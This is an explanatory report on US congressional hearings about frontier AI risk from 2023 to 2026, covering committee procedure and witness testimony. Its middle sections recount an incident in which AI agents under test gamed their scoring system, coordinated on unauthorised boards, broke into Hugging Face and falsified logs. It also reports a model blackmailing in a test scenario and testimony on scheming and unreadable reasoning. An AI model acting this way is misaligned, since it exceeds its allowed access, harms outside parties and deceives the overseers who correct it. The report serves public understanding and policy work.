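# Congressional hearings on frontier AI risk and the case for cross-party technical expertise in legislatures

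## What is a congressional hearing, and who advises Congress on technology?

The United States Congress writes federal law and oversees how the government carries it out. Since 2023 its committees have questioned AI developers, researchers and former employees of AI companies about the risk that the most capable AI systems will cause catastrophic harm or escape human control. They usually do this at hearings, which are formal committee sessions where witnesses testify and answer members' questions, normally in public and on the record. Congress has not passed a general law on the risk of catastrophic harm or loss of control from AI.

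### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract or writing a program, while a narrow system does only one. The term is awkward to write into a statute because a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years.

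*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on these models, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Its categories of risk, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, cover much of what lawmakers ask about. They include malicious use, in which a person uses a model for crime, a cyberattack, or work on biological or chemical weapons, and malfunction, which includes the possible loss of human control. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes loss of control as a situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. The report also covers effects on society, such as those on jobs.

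Lawmakers also ask about AI systems that automate AI research. Such a system would do part of the work of designing and training its own successors. The main worry is that capabilities could then grow faster than companies can test them or legislatures can respond. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had a "frontier AI safety framework", a document that sets out the tests and precautions a company plans as its models improve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). These frameworks give members of Congress fairly concrete plans to ask about.

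### How a committee prepares a hearing

Each House or Senate committee has a jurisdiction, meaning the subjects on which it may hold hearings and send bills to the floor. Its chair belongs to the majority party, and its ranking member is the senior member from the minority party. The chair chooses the topics and dates of hearings and has the main say over who testifies. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so they will take over the chairs when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

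Congressional hearings have different purposes. A legislative hearing gathers information on a subject on which the committee may write or amend a bill, according to *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. The committee does not need a bill to hold the hearing and does not have to produce one afterwards. An oversight hearing reviews how the executive branch, meaning the president's departments and agencies, carries out policy. Senate committees also hold confirmation hearings for the president's nominees. Because an AI company is not part of the executive branch, a hearing with its chief executive is, strictly speaking, legislative, or investigative if members allege wrongdoing. A hearing with the officials who test AI models for the government would be oversight. In practice the purposes overlap, and an investigation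 often ends in a proposed law.

Committee staff look for witnesses and often interview them before the chair sends a formal invitation, according to the guide to arranging witnesses in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) series. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite only witnesses who share the same view. They often put witnesses with differing views on the same panel so that they can respond to each other.

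The minority usually negotiates for its witnesses. Some House committees let it choose a third of the witnesses and others one per panel, according to the House Rules Committee's *Committee Hearings* (2011), a training sheet for the then Republican majority. The minority also has a formal right to at least one day with its own witnesses if a majority of its members on the committee ask before the hearing ends. It rarely invokes this right, which the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) calls a "backstop". But in April 2017, the minority on the House Financial Services Committee used it to obtain a second day of hearings on a finance bill. Even when the minority invokes the right, the chair sets the date and place. The witnesses at an AI hearing may thus reflect a bargain between two party staffs more than the range of opinion among specialists.

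Witnesses file written testimony in advance. Senate rules require it at least one day before the hearing, and individual committees usually want it 24 to 72 hours ahead, according to the guide to witness testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) series. Staff can use that time to summarise the statements and draft questions. In the House, a "truth in testimony" rule also requires witnesses from outside government to disclose recent federal grants and contracts, including those of the organisation they represent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). A witness representing an AI company that sells to federal agencies would have to list those contracts.

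Members can also get questions from outside Congress. The House Rules Committee's 2011 training sheet encouraged Republican members to ask interest groups for questions, and to ask friendly witnesses what they wanted to be asked. It also warned that the other party might accuse members who did so of reading a lobbyist's script.

### How much time members have

At the hearing, members make opening remarks, the chair introduces the witnesses, and each witness gives a short oral version of their written statement. Members then question the witnesses. Many committees alternate between the parties in order of seniority, while some instead call on members in order of arrival.

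House rules give every member five minutes with each witness. In practice committees usually apply the five minutes to a whole panel, according to the House Rules Committee's *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*. Otherwise, forty members questioning five witnesses would need 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, but several of its committees have set their own.

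In a Senate hearing with ten senators and five witnesses, where each senator has five minutes for the whole panel, questioning lasts 50 minutes. If the senators divide their time evenly, each witness gets ten minutes, one from each senator. If a question and its answer together take 90 seconds, a senator can complete three exchanges. The senator could question three of the five witnesses once each, or ask a single witness one question and two follow-ups.

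Technical answers tend to need more than that. An executive might tell a senator that the company tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release. The senator may then want to know which capabilities, who ran the tests, what result would have stopped a release, and whether any model has come close to it. Including the opening question, that makes five exchanges, or seven and a half minutes. The senator runs out of time after the third, and the next senator, often from the other party, has other questions.

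Committees can work around this limit. Some Senate committees allow five minutes per witness, which in the same example would extend the questioning to 250 minutes, or more than four hours. A House committee may let selected members or its professional staff question a witness for up to an hour, with the time split equally between the parties. Some Senate committees also let staff ask questions. Senators often send written questions afterwards, which have no such time limit, but witnesses can then draft their answers with lawyers, and senators can't interrupt an evasive answer.

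Committees also learn a lot outside hearings. Authorised committees can take depositions, which are private interviews under oath, often conducted by staff lawyers. Much of the rest comes from phone calls between staff, voluntary requests for documents and closed-door briefings. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* describes such informal methods as the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations. Hearings leave a public record, and Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of an open session within 21 business days.

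### Invitation, subpoena and oath

Most witnesses come at a committee's invitation, which they accept because a hearing lets them publicise their views. They may decline an invitation but not a subpoena, which is a legal order to appear or to hand over documents.

Most House committee chairs can issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. In the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee can do so without the ranking member's consent; other chairs generally need that consent or a committee vote. If committees keep these rules in 2027, most Democratic chairs in the House will be able to subpoena an AI executive over Republican objections, while most in the Senate will need the ranking Republican's consent or a committee vote.

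A subpoena must also serve a legislative purpose. Courts interpret this requirement broadly, so any topic on which Congress could pass a law normally meets it, although the Supreme Court has said that Congress may not "expose for the sake of exposure". An AI company's safety practices would seem to qualify easily, but private company affairs with no bearing on any possible law would not.

The D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, restated in a July opinion that anyone who wilfully defies a valid subpoena commits a misdemeanour. The penalty can include up to a year in prison. Before any prosecution, the committee reports the refusal, the full chamber votes to hold the witness in contempt, and the case goes to a federal prosecutor. The Justice Department maintains that it may then decline to prosecute. A conviction punishes the witness but may not get Congress the information,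 so a chamber can also sue and ask a court to order compliance.

The Fifth Amendment lets witnesses refuse to answer questions when the answers could incriminate them, but it does not excuse them from attending. In *de la Torre v. Cassidy*, decided on 31 July 2026, the D.C. Circuit held that a witness under subpoena must appear and claim the right in response to specific questions, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's note *D.C. Circuit Reaffirms That Congressional Witnesses Must Appear to Invoke the Fifth* (2026).

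An oath makes less legal difference than it appears to. Most committees rarely require one at legislative hearings, and lying to a committee can be a crime without it. One federal statute punishes false statements in a committee's "investigations and reviews", sworn or not, and another punishes perjury, which requires an oath. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), both carry a maximum sentence of five years in an ordinary case, and both require the prosecutor to prove that the falsehood was wilful and material, which means capable of influencing the committee. An oath exposes the witness to a second charge, which can apply even if the hearing does not count as an investigation or review. That charge is harder to prove in one respect, because the general perjury statute retains a traditional two-witness requirement.

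Both laws are most effective against false statements of plain fact. An executive who swears that a safety test took place, knowing that it did not, runs a serious legal risk, but one who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at two per cent runs very little, whatever the true figure. Omitting a fact is also fairly safe, because a conviction for concealment under the false-statements law requires proof that the witness had a legal duty to disclose it. A member who wants a particular fact on the record therefore has to ask for it directly, within the five minutes.

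### From committee to law

After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to one or more committees with jurisdiction, and most bills go no further. A committee that takes up a bill may hold a hearing. Its members then meet to amend the text (a "markup") and vote on whether to report it to the full chamber (the "floor"). The House and the Senate must both pass the same text.

A simple majority can pass a bill in the Senate, but opponents can block the vote by prolonging debate. Ending debate requires a cloture vote, which typically takes three-fifths of the Senate's members, according to Congress's *Legislative Glossary*. The Senate set the threshold at two-thirds when it created the procedure in 1917 and lowered it in 1975, according to *Congress*, a University of Central Florida textbook chapter. Apart from some budget measures, a contested bill therefore needs 60 of 100 votes,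 and a party with fewer seats needs votes from the other party.

The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* observes that overrides are rare, so Congress usually has to accommodate the president's position while writing the bill. A frontier AI bill from the new Democratic majorities would need either the signature of Donald Trump, a Republican, or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Any bill that has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

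### Who advises members

Every member has a personal staff, which works only for that member and has to cover every subject the member votes on. Committee staff work for either the majority or the minority on the subjects in their committee's jurisdiction. They find witnesses and draft many of the questions.

Other advisers serve both parties. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is a nonpartisan staff shared by all members and committees, and it answers their research requests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor, and its Science, Technology Assessment and Analytics team (STAA) studies new technologies for lawmakers. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress from 1972 until it lost its funding in 1995. It worked only on technology assessment, which is expert analysis of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy options.

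## What have public hearings on frontier AI risk covered since 2023?

Between May 2023 and September 2026, the main hearings on frontier AI shifted their focus from licensing developers to staying ahead of China, and then back to loss of control. The last shift came after AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers in July 2026.

### Proposals to license developers, 2023

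Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, less than six months after his company released ChatGPT. He appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording in which software imitating his voice read remarks written by ChatGPT.

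Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license the development of models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Those standards would include tests of whether a model could do dangerous things, such as copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent auditors would check the results. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, also wanted an agency, and suggested a safety review before a model's wide release, like the review for new medicines. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, preferred rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Google and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main competitors, had no witnesses on the panel.

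The difference between Altman's approach and Montgomery's matters a good deal for loss of control. A licence binds a company while it is still developing a model, whereas a rule about uses applies once someone uses the model, for instance in hiring or medicine. Such a rule could easily miss harm that a model causes during testing, which is when the 2026 break-in happened.

Blumenthal raised the risk of catastrophe by quoting Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But he then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Altman did not say that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world" until Marcus pointed out that he had not said what his worst fear was. If another witness had not noticed the omission, the senators might have moved on.

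Members of both parties seemed open to an agency. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, suggested one that would be nimbler and smarter than Congress. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

The same subcommittee heard more detailed warnings on 25 July 2023 from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Amodei's main concern was biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying what its models could contribute to an attack. He said tests showed that existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated that models might fill in all of them within two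 or three years if progress continued. He asked Congress to secure the supply of advanced chips, require testing and auditing of powerful new models, and fund better ways of measuring what models can do.

Bengio testified that he and other researchers had once expected human-level AI to take several decades or more, but now thought it possible within two decades or even a few years. The shorter estimates worried him most because they would leave governments too little time to prepare. Russell, like Altman, favoured an agency. He also wanted a compulsory "kill switch" for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and recalls of products that break the rules. Three years later, senators were questioning witnesses about AI systems that had broken into other computers, which had seemed a distant possibility in 2023.

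In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing in a joint framework, while Senate leaders moved much of the discussion into private sessions called the AI Insight Forums.

### Former insiders, 2024

By the subcommittee's hearing on 17 September 2024, the witnesses no longer included any employees of frontier model developers. Helen Toner had sat on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023. William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years, and David Evan Harris had worked at Meta. Margaret Mitchell had left Google and was a researcher at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for storing and sharing AI models. Blumenthal was still the subcommittee's chair and Hawley its ranking member.

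Toner said that many people in Washington treated artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, as science fiction or a marketing phrase. She said the leading companies were seriously trying to build it, and many of their staff thought they might succeed soon. Saunders said the earliest plausible date was about three years away.

Saunders also testified from first-hand knowledge that, for long periods, security weaknesses at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Investigators could check this claim against company records, which made it more useful to an oversight committee than his forecast of when general intelligence would arrive, an informed guess that he could not prove.

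The insiders asked for whistleblower protections, more disclosure by companies and outside testing. Harris argued that voluntary self-regulation did not work. Their proposals were more modest than a licensing agency. Most of them addressed the government's lack of knowledge about what was going on inside the companies, a problem that licensing would also have faced.

### Competition with China, 2025

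Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Ted Cruz of Texas became chair of its Commerce Committee. On 8 May he held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". Altman testified again, with Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD; Michael Intrator, who runs the data-centre company CoreWeave; and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft. No independent safety researcher was on the panel.

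Cruz wanted to know how Congress could help American companies stay ahead of China, and the witnesses asked for more electricity, faster permits, wider exports and a single set of national rules. Altman said that requiring government approval before companies release AI models would be "disastrous", though he still supported some federal regulation if it did not slow companies down. His position is hard to reconcile with the licensing agency he had proposed two years earlier, because a licence that an agency can withhold is a form of government approval. His interests had changed since then, and so had the politics, as the new chair regarded European-style regulation as a threat to American leadership.

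The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, usually called the China committee, held a hearing on the AI race with China on 25 June 2025, titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chaired it. The witnesses were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst.

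Despite the title, loss of control came up repeatedly. Clark expected "truly transformative technology" around the end of 2026 and asked for tighter controls on chip exports. He also described a test in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario, and said that nobody would want such a system to design its successor. Beall warned against a race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people's abilities) that neither country could control. The ranking member, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released before people know it is safe. Even at the height of interest in competition, some members saw the race itself as dangerous.

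At a joint hearing on 17 December 2025, two House Homeland Security subcommittees discussed an attack that had already happened (House Homeland Security Committee, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*). According to Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude to carry out largely autonomous espionage against about 30 targets. The four witnesses included Logan Graham, from the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous capabilities in its models, and Royal Hansen, a security executive at Google. The attack was a case of misuse, because the AI was working for the people who directed it, but it showed how little human direction a complex attack now needed.

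Members openly admitted their uncertainty. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma, the Republican chair of the oversight subcommittee, called the subject an "exploratory exercise for so many of us that are not experts", apparently at this hearing. Axios found that lawmakers from both parties were still working out how regulating AI threats would work at all.

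### Cybersecurity hearings in the first half of 2026

The House subcommittee on cybersecurity returned to frontier models on 4 June 2026. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists four witnesses. Two represented frontier developers: Sandra Joyce of Google and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, which frontier AI companies set up. The others were Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group.

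The discussion was about how attackers and defenders use AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed its subjects as AI-driven changes in cybersecurity, the resilience of critical infrastructure, and American leadership in new technologies. The chair, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, mentioned a joint investigation with the China committee into the spread of Chinese AI models. His opening statement, published by the Homeland Security Committee, also mentions roundtables and briefings with the leading AI laboratories, so members had been questioning the companies outside formal hearings for months.

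On 30 July, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI and communications networks. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the full committee, raised OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier that models under test had attacked Hugging Face. She called the incident unprecedented and asked about both it and the danger that AI could help design new pathogens, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. She questioned Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, who had written about the subject in his testimony, and argued for a strong federal testing programme. She also recalled helping to write the first federal AI policy about six years before, according to the published transcript (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

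### The Hugging Face incident

The systems involved were AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. The agents found ways to cheat and tried to get false solutions past the automated system that scored them. They divided the work of studying that system among themselves, and this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

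Chris Painter, president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI models, gave the Senate figures on an attack by OpenAI's agents, as reported by Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. It launched about 10,000 of them, and roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the break-in.

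METR's information is better than most outsiders get, but limited. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, and that METR took no payment from the company for the assessment. They looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but both matters were outside the assessment's scope. OpenAI later said that the models had also got into accounts on four other public services, where it found no evidence of wider effects.

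The agents also falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, although METR described the falsification it found as small in scale. The investigators had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the hacking. They did not catch it lying in its analysis, but Mother Jones reports that they were not confident they would have noticed. This problem probably affects the counts of messages and agents less than the account of the agents' motives, which depends on reading the transcripts correctly.

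Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the incident felt more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover" compared with the incidents of six months earlier. There is no agreed scale for such a judgement. METR concluded more narrowly that the attack served mainly to find out how the scoring system worked, which is easier to defend. That is far from an attempt to seize power, but the agents did break into an outside company and cover their tracks without being told to do either.

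Hawley, by now the chair of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, opened an investigation on 9 September. In a letter to Altman, he cited three Anthropic researchers who had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He asked 16 detailed questions and requested answers and documents by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Blumenthal sent a separate letter about reports that the agents had used public websites to coordinate. By then Anthropic and Meta had also reported breaches by their own agents.

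The most serious charge in Hawley's letter was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the test continue. He based the charge on OpenAI's internal investigation, as Axios reported, and called the company's conduct "reckless". METR could not confirm or refute the charge because its assessment did not establish when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. Hawley also objected that the investigators could not query an unreleased model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted many details about it.

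### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census held its hearing on 30 September 2026, the day before OpenAI's answers were due, so members had to question witnesses without them. The hearing's full title was "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Five witnesses testified under oath on a single panel: Painter; Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; and Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company.

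Nobody from OpenAI, Hugging Face or a federal agency testified. Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI replied that the invitation had arrived on the Friday, five days before the hearing, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Five days is short notice for a chief executive, though OpenAI could have offered to send somebody else. Hawley could not easily have compelled Altman to attend, because a subpoena would generally have required a vote or the consent of the subcommittee's ranking member, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat.

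Much of the contact between politicians and the industry that month took place in private. Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged a closed-door briefing for 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The day before the hearing, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met privately with AI executives. The White House then announced a voluntary safety accord, which Altman had signed, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

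#### What the researchers told the senators

In the introduction to his written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter said he wanted policymakers to have reliable facts about what AI systems had done. He told the senators that the agents had spent days concealing their cheating, and that the break-in was an "offshoot" of a more ambitious effort to beat the tests. He said agents now finish work that takes human experts days, and produce so much of it that companies use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. He asked companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents of unwanted behaviour (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Several senators supported him. Kim was concerned that nobody knew how many incidents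 companies had not disclosed.

Hobbhahn spoke about "scheming", which he defines in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) as a model knowingly deceiving people to pursue its own goals while hiding its abilities and intentions. He said researchers already observe such behaviour. He also thought companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. In the same post he cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company was measuring its own work, and a model that leads a task under supervision is still less capable than one that could replace the researchers.

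His main proposal was "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers would have the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. This would address one weakness of METR's assessment, which began after the event, lasted six days and covered one incident. He also asked for better monitoring and for models whose reasoning people can read, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Apollo Research tests models and offers a monitoring tool, so it might gain business from such requirements. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to ask other specialists about the design of the rules.

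Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Investigators can read these steps to find out what a model was trying to do. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. A year earlier, researchers had studied an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and which people could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said other models could be trained to translate, but he called that solution "very brittle" and knew of no reliable one. People would also have to trust the AI system that produced the translation.

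Kokotajlo was the most pessimistic about where this was leading. In his oral statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he put the chance that companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. Groups of agents could then be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People at the companies would be like a board of directors whose entire company consisted of AI systems, and they would depend on those systems to explain what was happening. He expected tests to become less informative as models get better at recognising them. He noted that the agents in the July incident had apparently scored reasonably well on tests of whether they followed human intentions.

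Every stage of this argument is uncertain, and the 50 per cent figure is a personal guess. The claim about supervision had more evidence than the date did, because METR had just relied on a model involved in the incident to investigate it.

Kokotajlo wanted much more disclosure, noting that METR had examined only one of several incidents at OpenAI. According to LaCasse, the disclosures would include incident logs and the share of computing power that companies use for safety research. Kokotajlo also wanted companies to use less computing power for AI research and development. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for it, and suggested 10 per cent as an example. A company that uses exactly half would then cut its research computing by four-fifths, freeing 40 per cent of its total for other purposes, such as serving customers or safety research. This limit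 was the only proposal by the safety researchers that would slow development directly. Its advantage over a licence is a measurable target, but inspectors would have to decide what counts as AI research, and companies would have a strong incentive to relabel it.

Three of the five witnesses worked for organisations that specialise in the dangers of advanced AI. LaCasse found the panel mostly agreed that frontier systems will outgrow their developers' control. Given how the chair chooses witnesses, their agreement is weak evidence of what AI specialists in general believe.

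Gaudette, speaking from an industrial security perspective, said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial equipment, though not necessarily producing new kinds of attack. He described an attempted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system helped the attacker find and target the network that ran the utility's equipment. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its factory-set passwords. Many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money even to monitor their networks, so he asked for better information-sharing and a clear federal contact during attacks. These measures would help against both criminals using AI and AI agents that nobody had directed. The case for them doesn't depend on how soon companies will automate AI research.

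#### Hawley's case for liability

Hawley was not sure that AI threatened human extinction, but his case for liability did not depend on it. He said that AI agents are products, and that a company that makes a product recklessly should pay if the product shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room. He summarized this as "if you break it, you pay for it". The day before, he had announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users whose agents commit it. He was planning the bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat.

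His slogan goes further than the bill, at least as he described it. "You break it, you pay for it" suggests strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under a recklessness standard, the injured party also has to show that the company ignored a serious risk. In a case like Hugging Face, liability would depend largely on when OpenAI's staff learned what the agents were doing and how they responded. METR did not establish those facts, and Hawley was still trying to get them.

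Ohm thought existing law covered part of the problem. Injured parties could try negligence or product-liability claims in state courts, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI said the case had no merit. But Ohm expected years of "confusing case law" and saw a particular gap in criminal law. Hacking offences usually require proof of intent, and Congress wrote them with human offenders in mind. If an agent breaks into a computer and no person meant it to, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge.

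He therefore recommended strict liability when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to let victims sue developers and those who deploy agents. Under strict liability, courts would not need to decide what OpenAI knew. Companies would also have to pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented. That might be fair because they chose to undertake the activity, but it could also discourage useful products.

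Liability has another limitation under either standard. It deters companies by making them expect to pay damages, so it is strongest when harm is limited, the victim can identify the cause, and the company can afford to pay. A company could compensate Hugging Face, but none could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and a court would hear the case only afterwards. Hawley's proposal therefore fits the incidents of 2026 better than the extinction warnings in his letter to Altman, for which rules on development and testing seem more relevant.

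Hawley flatly rejected a request from some AI companies for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors and might prevent the companies from agreeing to slow down. He said they would use the exemption to collude and write their own regulations.

#### The argument about China

Most of the other Republicans were closer to President Trump's position. Rick Scott of Florida said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to "destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa supported stronger safeguards but opposed a pause, because China would not pause as well. Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the full committee, had a similar worry and said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not.

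Gallego questioned the assumption behind this. China strictly controls the internet and social media, and he doubted that its government would let AI agents "go crazy" in its economy. His point is reasonable for agents that the public can use but less persuasive for development, since a government can censor chatbots while encouraging its laboratories to build more capable models. The Hugging Face agents, for example, escaped from a company's internal test. Even if Ernst is right that China would not copy an American pause, the United States might not be safer with systems that its own companies cannot control. Kokotajlo had suggested that slower frontier development in the United States would slow China's progress too. If he is right, a pause would shrink the American lead less than Ernst feared. The senators did not resolve these questions in the time they had.

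The disagreement did not exactly follow party lines. Peters, a Democrat, shared much of Ernst's concern and was closer to her position than Hawley, a Republican, was to President Trump's. The parties differed more clearly over whether rules should be compulsory. Kim said voluntary commitments were not enough, and Blumenthal dismissed the accord, which Trump had called "morally binding", because a company could stop being morally bound. He promoted his earlier bill with Hawley, which would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about transparency and incident reporting, which are less divisive than liability or a pause.

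The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan. Kokotajlo repeated his call for transparency and a slower pace at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, where representatives of OpenAI and three other developers did testify (dpa-AFX, *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing*, 2026). The Senate soon turned back to China. On 3 December the Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, over concerns that advanced chips could have reached Beijing.

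## What do hearings achieve?

A hearing can have at least five effects. It can inform members, set the political agenda, put claims on the record, press companies or agencies to act, and win attention for the members asking the questions. These effects are easy to confuse because one hearing may have several at once. A bill or company announcement that follows a hearing might also have come without it. The table lists evidence that would help tell the effects apart.

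| Possible effect | Evidence that would show it | What can look like it |
|---|---|---|
| Informing members | Members change their questions, amendments or votes in line with what a witness told them | An expert on the panel whose testimony changes nothing |
| Setting the agenda | Bills and press coverage increase more than on similar subjects without a hearing | A committee taking up a subject that was already in the news |
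| Putting claims on the record | A later investigation, lawsuit or hearing relies on the testimony | A transcript that nobody uses |
| Pressing companies or agencies | An organisation changes course, and its own documents link the change to Congress | A change it had already planned, or made because of a lawsuit |
| Winning attention for the questioner | Members gain coverage or votes when they make more speeches in hearings | A popular member who also happens to speak a lot |

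Political scientists have good data on who testifies and when members make speeches. They know much less about whether members learn anything.

### Which witnesses committees hear

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, uses records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. About 25 per cent of the witnesses worked for the federal bureaucracy, 9 per cent for corporations and 8 per cent for think tanks or universities. Congress now hears roughly a fifth as many witnesses as it did in the late 1970s.

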